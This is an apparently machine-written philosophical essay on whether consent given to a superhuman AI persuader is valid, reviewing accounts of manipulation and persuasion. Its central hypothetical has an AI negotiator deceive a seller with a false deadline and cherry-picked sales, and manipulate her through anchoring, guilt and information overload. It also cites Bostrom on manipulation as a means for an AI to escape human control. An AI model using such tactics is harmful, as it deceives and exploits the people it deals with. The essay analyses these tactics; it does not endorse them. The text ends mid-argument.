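# Manipulation and legitimate persuasion in bargaining with superhuman persuaders

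## Bargaining, persuasion and consent: the terms of the question

A bargain is an agreement in which two parties exchange things on terms that each accepts. Most people treat a bargain as binding because both sides consented. It is unclear what that consent is worth when one side is a superhuman persuader, able to argue, frame choices and read people far better than any human. This question belongs partly to the ethics of influence, where philosophers try to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, and partly to the theory of bargaining and the psychology of judgement.

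### What a bargain is

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a range of possible outcomes, any of which both sides would prefer to no agreement. The ends of the range are the two sides' reservation prices, the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $15,000 to its owner, any price in between leaves both better off, and they bargain over how to divide the $5,000 difference.

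Schelling argued that the contest ends when one side concedes because it believes the other won't. A buyer therefore gains by making his own refusal believable. For instance, he could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He then needs only to tell the seller the truth about the bet.

Schelling denied that intelligence or skill in debate always helps a bargainer, and remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. But the buyer with the bet changes only his own incentives, and the house is still worth as much to the seller as it was before. Someone who could change the seller's view of what the house is worth to her would have a different kind of power, because he could move her end of the bargaining range and get her to accept a price she would have refused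 when the talks began.

### Four ways of getting a yes

Here, the persuader is the party that tries to influence a decision, and the target is the person whose decision it is. In *Autonomy*, the bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum (2021) classify the ways a persuader can influence a target, using medical cases that make the differences clear.

Rational persuasion means giving the target relevant reasons and evidence to assess. For example, a doctor goes through the evidence on back surgery and physical therapy with a patient and reminds him that his pain comes and goes. He decides against the operation. The doctor wanted that result, but she achieved it by giving him information relevant to his choice.

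Coercion is getting agreement by a threat that makes the consequences of refusal too bad to accept, as when a robber demands your money or your life. A surgeon who honestly says that you will die without an operation gives you a similar choice but does not coerce you. DeGrazia and Millum explain the difference in terms of what the target is entitled to. On their account, a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than she *should* be. The robber has no right to impose the risk of death, while the surgeon did not create it. By the same reasoning, a buyer who says "take my price or I walk away" normally makes no threat, since the seller is not entitled to his business.

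Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, by lying or misleading. For example, a surgeon might list infection, bleeding and pain as the possible side effects of an operation and leave out the risk of a stroke. Every word is true, but she still deceives the patient because she knows he will take the list to be complete.

The guilt-tripping doctor is harder to classify. Her patient asks her to send his records to another practice. She sighs, looks him in the eye and tells him how bad she feels that he is leaving, and he backs down. She has threatened nothing and may have said nothing false. This is manipulation, meaning influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers dispute the exact definition. Some tie manipulation to bypassing reason and others to trickery or pressure, and many count deception as a form of it.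 The definition needs the word "objectionable" because plenty of non-rational influence is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which tells the employer very little about what the candidate is like day to day.

### When a yes counts

Consent matters because, as DeGrazia and Millum explain, a person who consents waives a right, and an act that would have wronged her becomes permissible. Valid consent is agreement that has this effect. For example, a surgeon who cuts into a competent patient commits assault unless the patient has given permission. Likewise, a stranger who drives off in your van is a thief unless you sold or lent it to him.

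Most of the detailed work on the conditions for consent comes from medicine. DeGrazia and Millum hold that consent is the same thing in other areas of life, although the information people need differs by setting. Their list has five elements, including the capacity to decide and some sign of agreement, such as a nod or a signature. For a competent adult who has plainly said yes, three conditions remain: nobody coerced her, nobody deceived her, and she adequately understood what she was agreeing to.

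A case from DeGrazia and Millum shows how the last two differ. Diego has a sore neck. A friend offers to crack it but twists too far, and Diego wakes up the next day unable to turn his head. The friend was foolish, but Diego's consent was valid. In a second version, an osteopath offers the same twist, knowing that it is unsafe and hoping the injury will bring her more business. Diego understands as much as he did in the first version, yet most people would say that his consent is now invalid. The osteopath has used knowledge he lacks to control his decision.

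The understanding condition for consent sets a low bar. DeGrazia and Millum require the person consenting to understand that she is giving consent, what counts as giving it, and what the other party may do once she has. She does not have to know whether the deal is wise. Competent adults have a right to decide foolishly, so a seller's acceptance of a bad price is not in itself evidence that her consent was defective.

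Other philosophers require more. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, holds that binding consent must be voluntary, which he takes to exclude undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage as well as coercion. If the three conditions are enough, a seller has consented even when a better negotiator honestly persuaded them to accept a lower price. On Simmons's view, the negotiator's greater skill might itself count against the deal, depending on what makes an advantage unfair.

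Ethicists also disagree about whether manipulation invalidates consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that it does. DeGrazia and Millum think manipulation is wrong, other things being equal, but does not by itself invalidate consent, because a manipulated person can still have good options and all the information she needs.

### The superhuman persuader

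A superhuman persuader is a system that changes what people believe or do much more reliably than the best human persuaders, across many subjects and people. An AI that outperformed the best human persuaders only at selling cars would not qualify.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, winning support and encouraging the courses of action that the AI wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system could fall far short of that and still be more persuasive than every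 individual it met.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wider public. In a post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might have very strange results. Two years later, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

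There is reason to doubt that superhuman persuaders can exist. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a natural and profitable use for AI models, but it also mentions an evolutionary argument that there should be no easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a human. How persuasive current systems are has to be tested by experiment.

An AI may also lack intentions in the human sense, which is a problem for any definition of manipulation or deception that requires them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One can drop the requirement, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. The problem is perhaps less acute in bargaining, because a person has usually sent the AI to get a good price and keeps the gain.

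### The workshop

In a hypothetical case, a woman owns a workshop that she would not sell for less than £500,000, and nobody has pressed her to sell. She then spends an afternoon talking to an AI that acts for a buyer, and sells for £380,000. During the talks, the AI makes six moves.

1. It points out that the roof needs replacing, at a cost of £40,000. This is true, she did not know it, and she can check it.
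2. It describes three similar workshops nearby that sold cheaply last year. It leaves out two that sold for more than £500,000.
3. It opens the bidding at £240,000.
4. It tells her that the offer lapses at six o'clock, when the buyer will sign for another building. There is no other building.
5. It praises her fairness, and then lets her know how badly the buyer's family will take it if she disappoints them.
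6. It makes forty separate claims about the property market in ten minutes.

The opening bid works by anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes adjustment from an anchor as one of several mental short cuts that usually serve people well but lead to predictable errors. Such an error is a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of human judgement from what the evidence or the person's own aims support. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to produce an irrelevant number, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical guess was 45 per cent when the wheel stopped at 65, and 25 per cent when it stopped at 10.

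Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop at the first figure that seems plausible. Or the anchor may bring to mind whatever fits it, so that an owner who hears £240,000 thinks about the old wiring and forgets the good light.

The effect is large in negotiations. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect) between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement. Failed talks have no final price, so this correlation may overstate the benefit of an ambitious first offer. Ambitious offers led to more failed talks and left their recipients less satisfied. In two further experiments, Petrowsky and colleagues traced both problems to anger. The effects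 of first offers also shrank as negotiations grew more complex, so anchoring works best in simple ones like the sale of a workshop, where price is the only issue. An AI that could judge how low it could bid without insulting the owner might keep most of the price advantage while avoiding most of the added risk of failed talks and dissatisfaction.

The roof and the deadline are the easy parts of the case. Mentioning the roof is rational persuasion, because it shows the owner that the workshop is worth £40,000 less to her than she had thought, which gives her good reason to come down to £460,000. The deadline is a lie. Schelling distinguished deceiving someone about the facts from purely tactical posturing, such as a buyer declaring that he will go no higher when both sides know he could afford to. Inventing a rival building is deception about the facts, and DeGrazia and Millum would call the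 owner's consent invalid if she would otherwise have refused.

But suppose the AI had never mentioned a deadline and the owner had still sold for £380,000. The roof explains £40,000 of the fall in her price, which leaves £80,000 unexplained. The list of cheap sales resembles the surgeon's list of side effects, but a patient expects a full account from her surgeon, and a seller may not expect one from the other side's negotiator. The low bid states nothing false, and human buyers make such bids every day. The AI's flattery and guilt are the tactics the doctor used to keep her patient. Each of the forty claims may be a good reason on its own, but the owner has only fifteen seconds for each, and rational persuasion is supposed to leave the target able to assess what she hears.

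Human salesmen use all of these moves, and few people think that a little flattery invalidates a sale. But the moves would work more reliably for a superhuman persuader. DeGrazia and Millum observe that consent is either valid or not, while control comes in degrees, and that the threshold at which control invalidates consent is a matter of judgement. A tactic that falls well below that threshold when a human uses it might not when an AI does.

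Philosophers who hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason would judge each move by how it affects the owner's thinking. A more permissive view is that persuasion without lies or threats leaves consent free, so only the deadline could invalidate the sale. The strictest view is that no one can freely consent to a superhuman persuader, whichever moves it makes. Others think such consent can be free under certain conditions. Some economists argue that competitive markets reward the exploitation of human weaknesses. If so, buyers who use such an AI will tend to drive out those who refuse to.

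## The view that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason

The doctor who guilt-tripped her patient never argued that he would get better care by staying. Many philosophers generalise from cases like hers. They think that because rational persuasion works through the target's reason, manipulation must bypass or undermine that reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view in the literature and argues that it is false.

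Gorin uses "reason" to mean fairly ordinary abilities: revising beliefs in line with logic, weighing options against one's own values, changing one's mind when new information comes in, and acting on one's judgement about what to do. It is hard to say what counts as bypassing or undermining these abilities. Crude versions of the view exclude most of what people call manipulation, and the obvious fix makes the view cover a great deal of influence that nobody objects to.

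### Bypassing reason altogether

Taken literally, bypassing means that the target's reasoning plays no part in what she does. An example would be a cinema selling more cola by flashing a message too briefly for the audience to notice. Popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal advertising, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but if it worked as people imagine, it would clearly be manipulation.

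The philosopher Eric Cave describes a more ordinary way to bypass reason. He distinguishes a person's conscious wants from motives that move her without her awareness, and uses "motive manipulation" for influencing someone through the unconscious ones. In one of Cave's examples, which Gorin repeats, you have grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway to the theatre, you trigger her unconscious compulsion to check the stove. She turns for home and you both miss the play, as you had hoped.

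Very little everyday manipulation is like this. People who nag, exaggerate, flatter or sulk do not stop their targets from deliberating, and the workshop owner deliberates all afternoon. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works on unconscious motives.

Manipulation can even depend on the target's reasoning. In Gorin's main example, a presidential candidate called Jones is very sceptical about the existence of God but needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes scripture whenever he argues for his programme. The voters infer that he is like them, which gives them an apparent reason to support him, and they support him. Quoting scripture would not win their support if they were unable to draw that inference.

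### Hidden influence

A more promising idea is that manipulation escapes the target's notice, so she never gets the chance to reason about it. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version in 1981. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) sets out Ware's four conditions. The manipulator changes what the target chooses, or why she chooses it. He does so by restricting her alternatives or structuring them (Ware's example of structuring is withholding information). She does not know, or does not understand, how he is affecting her choice. And he is someone we would normally hold responsible for the results.

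Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the idea its best-known form in 2019. They defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of.

Framing is probably the best case for this account. Gorin imagines a ninety-year-old patient who insists on an expensive treatment. Her doctor thinks it would be wasted on her and does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. Both statements are true and give the same information. She knows the survival rate but does not realise that the wording determined her decision.

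Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are a problem for the idea that manipulation must be hidden, because they are hard to overlook and often work on people who know exactly what is going on. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intentions even when his methods are in plain view. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't hiding his intentions. The reply works even less well for bargaining, where each side knows from the start that the other wants a better price.

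Hiddenness can't be all that matters, because a persuader can also manipulate someone after announcing its tactics. An AI might tell the workshop owner, "I am now going to make you feel guilty about the buyer's family," and then do it. The warning would give her a better chance of resisting, but the AI would still be guilt-tripping her.

### Non-rational influence

Perhaps, then, a person can be manipulated while fully aware of the influence, provided that the influence doesn't belong in her deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that manipulators add influences that are not reasons. Guilt trips and nagging would then count as manipulation, because the fortieth request for a phone adds no argument to the first.

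Many influences that bypass reason do not seem manipulative. A graphic picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, but few people think it manipulates him. Someone who asks you to imagine being on the receiving end of your own behaviour is appealing to your feelings as much as to any fact. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder that gets a colleague through a bad moment. He also points out that much of what we communicate depends on tone. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer. If every influence of this sort were manipulation, all language would be manipulative.

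A defender of this view could widen reason to include fitting emotions as responses to reasons. The picture of the lung would then be acceptable because fear is a fitting response to cancer. But we would already have to know which emotional appeals are fitting and which are manipulative, and we were relying on the definition to distinguish them.

### Influence that stops people tracking reasons

The strongest versions of the view focus on how manipulation damages reasoning, not on whether it bypasses it. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On this account, the pat on the shoulder and the picture of the lung are harmless because they do not make anyone deliberate worse. One of Gorin's cases illustrates Hanna's suggestion. Officials want a law that will strengthen their hold on power. They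 frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened people give too much weight to safety, and the bill passes with little opposition.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is more careful about how the damage happens. Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, the manipulator uses her reasoning for his own ends rather than switching it off. This explains the case of Jones and the religious voters rather well, since the voters reason sensibly from a false premise that Jones gave them.

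Even this may be too narrow, because Gorin thinks that people can manipulate with good reasons and sound arguments. He leads up to this claim with the case of Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James has not clouded his cousin's thinking. One could still object that Jacques was wrong about what follows from atheism, and that James exploited the error.

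Gorin offers two further cases to close that gap. In one, somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and sets about cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also correct. He thinks that the people in both cases were manipulated, even though they did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons.

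Intuitions about the abandoned lie may differ, since one could say that the liar was only preparing to manipulate you. But the case is directly relevant to the workshop. When the AI points out the roof, the owner checks and finds that it is right. This gives her some reason to trust the AI, which then gives her a list of cheap sales that leaves out the expensive ones.

Gorin's own definition is meant to cover all of this. As Cohen reports it, a manipulator deliberately influences someone without coercion and meets at least one of four conditions. He may believe she lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants. He may believe she has sufficient reason but not be motivated by it. He may be motivated by her reason but get her to act on a different one. Or he may use means, such as framing or background music, that do not reliably track reasons.

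Cohen has counterexamples to most of these clauses. A couple on a bad date, anxious to avoid silence, exchange half-baked theories and end up with a few badly supported beliefs, though neither has manipulated the other. In another case, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice for her own good. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plan to follow the advice himself. Cohen calls this manipulation, although Michael's motives and reasons are good.

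The clause about motives causes the most trouble in a bargain. A seller who truthfully mentions that the boiler is new does so because she wants a higher price, not because the buyer has a good reason to pay more. On Gorin's definition, she is manipulating him, and so is nearly everyone who argues honestly for a better deal. Cohen makes a similar point about egoists. If people always act from self-interest, all good advice has an ulterior motive, and we need a way to tell which ulterior motives matter, which the definition does not provide.

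Renzo's account also raises the question of which reasons a target has to track. If the workshop owner's reasons are purely financial, something went wrong when she accepted £380,000. But if she also has reason to be kind to a family who badly want the building, accepting a lower price might be a good response to her reasons. We can't use Renzo's account to judge the sale until we decide what her reasons were.

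### Trickery and pressure

Other philosophers start from the two things that manipulators most obviously do, which are to trick people and to lean on them.

Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle (1996) extends the idea beyond arguments in *Manipulative Actions*. He pictures the mind as having three main levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. To manipulate someone is to try to move her levers away from these settings. Anne Barnhill adds that this typically, or at least probably, goes against the target's interests.

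The model covers a wide range of cases. Iago gets Othello to dwell on a handkerchief, so he never has to prove that Desdemona is unfaithful. A charity can mislead donors by keeping quiet about how much of their money goes on salaries. The model also explains why a technique used to manipulate can also be used innocently. You might describe starving children in vivid detail so that a friend gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves. In Noggle's terms, you are trying to move your friend's levers towards the right settings, so you are counselling rather than manipulating him.

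Noggle holds that the influencer's own view determines what the right settings are. He models manipulation on lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse. Hanna thinks instead that manipulation requires the target's mental state or reasons to actually be faulty. The disagreement matters for an AI that has learned to overrate its own side's case, because Noggle would have to call it sincere.

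The main objection to trickery accounts is that manipulative pressure often involves no trick. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a bad cook who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Cohen's shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into a shop selling expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father often gives to charity and wants to set an example. He acts on his own values and his thinking isn't faulty, but the beggar has still manipulated him.

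In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King published one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation, which centres on pressure. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Resisting her would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. This suggests a scale that runs from rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, through manipulation to coercion.

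Cohen doubts that the scale works. Suppose a gang member threatens to punch you unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to refuse than the threat, yet only the threat is coercion. Much manipulation also involves no pressure, such as reading out a list of options in the order that makes people most likely to pick yours. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

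Describing manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases but does not explain why we use one word for both. In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to find the common element. He now argues that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leaves her with a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure leads her into akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a patient may know that he would be better off elsewhere but give in because he can't face the doctor's disappointment.

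This account is tidy, but pressure probably does not always work through weakness of will. A parent who buys the phone after a month of nagging may have sensibly decided that peace is worth the money. Cohen also describes a case in which manipulation leads to no mistake of any kind. Gabby does not mind whether she ends up with option A or option D. Daphne wants her to choose D, so she talks her into B, then C, then D, with reasonable arguments at every step. Gabby has nothing to regret, but Daphne has used her in a plan she did not know about.

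### Indifference and resemblance

Klenk thinks it is misguided to look for a special intention in manipulators. He argues that manipulators fail to care whether a method helps the target see what reasons she has. An honest persuader chooses a method because it does this, and would have chosen another if it did not. The method must also actually help her see those reasons. On his account, anyone who influences people without meeting both conditions is manipulating them. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk produced without regard for whether it is true.

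The account covers manipulation by pressure, since the bad cook does not care whether his threat gives his wife any insight into the merits of his food. It also explains how people can manipulate with good arguments. Klenk imagines a politician who argues well for protecting the environment but does not care about it. She wants votes, and would just as readily have argued for something else.

Klenk's account fits bargaining better than Gorin's definition because it does not require persuaders to care about the target's interests. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine can care only about sales without manipulating anyone, provided that he chose the poster because it shows people their reasons. A negotiator can likewise want the best price for her client and still insist on getting it by showing the other side why the price makes sense. But she can't reserve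 honest arguments for the customers they happen to work on and use tricks on everyone else.

A drawback of this view is that a lot of innocent behaviour counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other and that parents manipulate small children, often without doing anything wrong. He treats whether an act is manipulative as a separate question from whether it is objectionable.

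Cohen concludes from these failures that manipulation has no definition. He argues that it can't be identified by either the process of influence or its result. Someone can manipulate through a faultless process, for example by presenting a valid proof knowing that the listener won't be able to follow it and will be too embarrassed to say so. Manipulation can also produce an ideal result, as when a neighbour makes someone feel guilty about a wrong they really did by rubbing it in.

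His alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Clear cases share a set of features, none of them essential, and other cases resemble them to varying degrees. The central idea is operating a person as if she were a machine. The features include exploiting her psychological weaknesses, getting inside her head, not being open with her, causing effects she does not want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation.

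This probably describes how people use the word better than any of the definitions do. But it is less useful for deciding whether a contract stands, because that requires a yes or a no.

### Manipulators without intentions

Most of these accounts describe the manipulator as intending to do something, which makes them hard to apply to an AI if it has no human-like intentions. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. It could easily settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. An AI that learned to negotiate by trial and error might learn to flatter sellers in the same way, because they accepted lower prices when flattered.

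Human cases suggest that manipulation requires less intention than the definitions imply. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for manipulators to aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which is plausibly their purpose, but Joan never consciously intends this.

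How well these ideas apply to AI depends on the account. Noggle's early view requires the influencer to have opinions about the target's ideal beliefs and emotions, so a system without such opinions could not manipulate anyone. Hidden influence is easier to attribute to a machine, because whether the target notices the influence does not depend on the machine's mental states. Klenk's account seems especially well suited to AI, since an algorithm that keeps whichever messages sell is a clear example of indifference to reasons.

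In a footnote to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk withdraws an earlier argument that machines must be manipulative because they cannot care about our reasons. Perhaps something incapable of care cannot be careless either, in which case the category of manipulation would not apply to it.

Klenk's solution is to separate manipulating from being manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a robot with no intentions, Othello would be in the same position, with the same jealousy and false belief. Klenk proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever committed the injustice. Being lied to would be one such injustice.

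The proposal goes too far in places. Klenk accepts that a city's architecture has manipulated some citizens if its underpasses are too low for them to reach the public beach, but it seems more natural to say that the underpasses kept them out. Still, his basic distinction is sound, and it is the useful one for bargaining. Whether the workshop owner validly consented depends on what happened to her, and she can complain about it without a theory of the AI's mind. Blame can go to the buyer, who fits Baron's description of a reckless manipulator quite well if he told the AI to get the lowest price and never asked how.

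Klenk also discusses a chess player who feints on one side of the board and attacks on the other, so that the opponent defends the wrong side and loses. Klenk says the opponent was fooled but not manipulated, because the feint was within the rules and no rule of chess requires players to reveal their reasons to each other. Bargaining has some rules of this kind too, and much of the disagreement about the workshop is over what they are.

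### The six moves

The verdicts in the table are inferences from these philosophers' definitions, since none of the philosophers discusses the workshop. The inferences rest on the assumption that an AI can have whatever aims a definition requires. "Interference" stands for Renzo's account, "trickery" for Noggle's early one and "indifference" for Klenk's.

| Move | Hidden influence | Interference | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
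|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The roof | No | No | No | No | Only if the AI would as readily have used an empty point |
| 2. Three cheap sales, two dear ones left out | Yes, unless she could easily find the others | Yes, if leaving evidence out is interfering | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. The £240,000 bid | Yes, if she does not notice its pull | Yes, if the AI chose the figure to distort her estimate | Yes, if the AI thinks the figure should carry no weight | No | Yes, if the AI chose the figure for its pull |
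| 4. The false deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Flattery and guilt | No, if she sees what it is doing | Yes, if they crowd out her reasons | Yes, if the AI thinks the guilt unwarranted | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Forty claims in ten minutes | Doubtful, since she can see the flood | Yes, if the aim is to stop her weighing them | Not clearly, if every claim is true and relevant | Only if it wears her down | Yes |

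The accounts agree about the deadline, and all but Klenk's agree about the roof. On Klenk's account, an honest remark can be manipulative if the speaker did not care whether it was honest. The accounts disagree about the guilt trip mainly because it is so easy to notice. The selected sales, the low bid and the forty claims are harder cases, and each raises a different problem.

Whether the selected sales are manipulative depends largely on whether the owner expects a full account. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, but in his example the charity's donors assume that it is being candid with them. The owner may not form any false belief about the market if she treats the list as one side's case, but she probably will if the roof has convinced her that the AI is impartial.

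The low bid is evidence of what the buyer hopes to pay, which gives the seller a reason to revise her hopes. It also anchors her estimate of what the workshop is worth. Cohen includes the seller's version of this tactic, a high but not outrageous asking price, in a list of manipulations. His cluster account suggests a milder verdict for an ordinary low bid, because sellers expect one, and an influence that people expect is less like clear cases of manipulation.

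For Klenk, whether the £240,000 bid is manipulative depends on why the AI made it. A buyer who opens there because he hopes to pay about that much is revealing his aim, at least roughly. An AI that opens there because its records show that £240,000 brings sellers' prices down further than £260,000 is using the number for its effect on the seller. The owner hears the same bid either way. Klenk suggests that one could test for manipulation by modelling what the influencer would have done if a method had not revealed reasons. This should be easier with an AI than with a person, since testers can rerun the same negotiation with the same system many times, changing one thing at a time.

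Any account that examines statements one by one has trouble with a large volume of them. Noggle's early paper covers someone who floods a target with *irrelevant* information so that she can't concentrate on what matters, but the AI's forty claims may all be true and relevant. Cohen counts an overload of relevant information as manipulation too, and his case of the proof that the listener cannot follow shows why. Hanna and Renzo could agree, because the volume makes the owner deliberate worse, however good each claim is. But then whether the speech is manipulation depends on the listener. A surveyor might keep up with forty claims about the local market, so the speech that manipulates the owner would be rational persuasion for him.

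On Noggle's 2025 account, whether each of the three moves is manipulative would depend on whether the owner made a mistake. She makes one if she gives three sales too much weight or lets an arbitrary figure shift her valuation. It is less obvious that she makes one if she gives up checking forty claims and goes with her overall impression, since that may be the best she can do in the time she has.

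In a 2023 paper, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong as such. When it is wrong, it is wrong only because the manipulator has infringed some other right. Her view therefore requires a list of rights rather than a definition of manipulation. To defend it, she has to identify an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case, and there must be independent grounds for believing that the right exists. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation itself, but this would not help her, because the wrong would then be the manipulation.

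Gibert can easily explain why the false deadline wrongs the owner, since people plausibly have a right not to be lied to. The guilt trip is harder, because it is unclear whether anyone has a right not to be made to feel bad about driving a hard bargain. For the other three moves, Gibert would have to ask whether the owner has a right to see the expensive sales, to receive bids that aren't tuned to distort her estimate, or to have enough time to think. If the owner has none of these rights, then on Gibert's view the AI did not wrong her by making those moves, even if they account for most of the £80,000 that the roof does not explain.

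## The view that persuasion without lies or threats leaves consent free

On the permissive view, a competent adult's consent is valid unless the other side got it by lying or making threats. She is responsible for how she responds to charm, pressure or a well-chosen number. Someone who holds this view can believe that the AI manipulated the workshop owner and still think the sale binds her.

Some people hold a similar view about sex. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* describes liberals who find nothing wrong with sex that involves no force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances, and argues that they should still object to some seduction. Many people with permissive views about bargaining would probably also object to exploiting desperation, for example if the owner had to sell quickly to pay for an operation. But in this case she was under no pressure to sell before the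 AI called.

### The case for a lenient rule

Arguing well does not wrong the other party. If a surveyor persuades a seller to lower her price with evidence about her roof that she can't rebut, she has lost the argument but learned something true about the house. It would be strange if the same evidence stopped being a good reason to lower the price because a cleverer surveyor presented it.

Adults may also decide on whatever grounds they like. *Advertising and Behavior Control* (Arrington, 1982) describes a defence of advertising by the business professor Theodore Levitt. He thought that people who buy cosmetics want hope and adventure as well as powder, and would be less pleased with a literal description of the powder. Likewise, the workshop owner may care more about a family's gratitude than about £80,000. A critic who calls that a mistake has to decide for her what the building is for.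 Some critics of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller find judgements of this kind contemptuous.

A stricter rule would also disrupt ordinary trade. Arrington quotes an advertisement for a Revlon colour that comes "from east of the sun". If such exaggeration, flattery or an ambitious opening bid made consent invalid, customers could return almost anything they had bought, and nobody could rely on a signed contract. The rule might also harm the people it was meant to protect, because buyers would avoid anyone who could later undo a sale by claiming to have been charmed into it.

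One could answer that the law could leave ordinary selling alone, including a shop assistant's compliments, and set aside only agreements obtained by an exceptionally powerful persuader. This is a good answer to the argument from cost, but it creates a problem of proof. A court can establish that there was no rival building much more easily than it can establish how persuasive an AI was on a particular occasion. The answer also doesn't show that great persuasive skill is a wrong.

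### Galbraith and Hayek

The permissive view assumes that people bring their own wants to a bargain. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this assumption in "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that producers make both the goods and, largely through advertising, the desire for them. If so, they achieve little by satisfying that desire. Galbraith compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that fill him with a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The worry extended beyond left-wing critics of the market. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* quotes the economist Frank Knight, who in 1934 had already called sellers' persuasive influence one of the market system's most fundamental weaknesses.

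The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted Galbraith's premise that other people's efforts create many of our wants, but denied that this origin has any bearing on how important those wants are. He argued that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing what others have. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, but this doesn't make the taste for it worthless.

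This part of Hayek's reply seems right, and it applies to valuations as well as wants. If the owner values her workshop less after talking to the AI, she may simply have learned something.

Hayek also argued that producers influence wants but no producer can determine them. Each competes with all the others for the consumer's attention, and the example of other consumers is stronger than any advertisement. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

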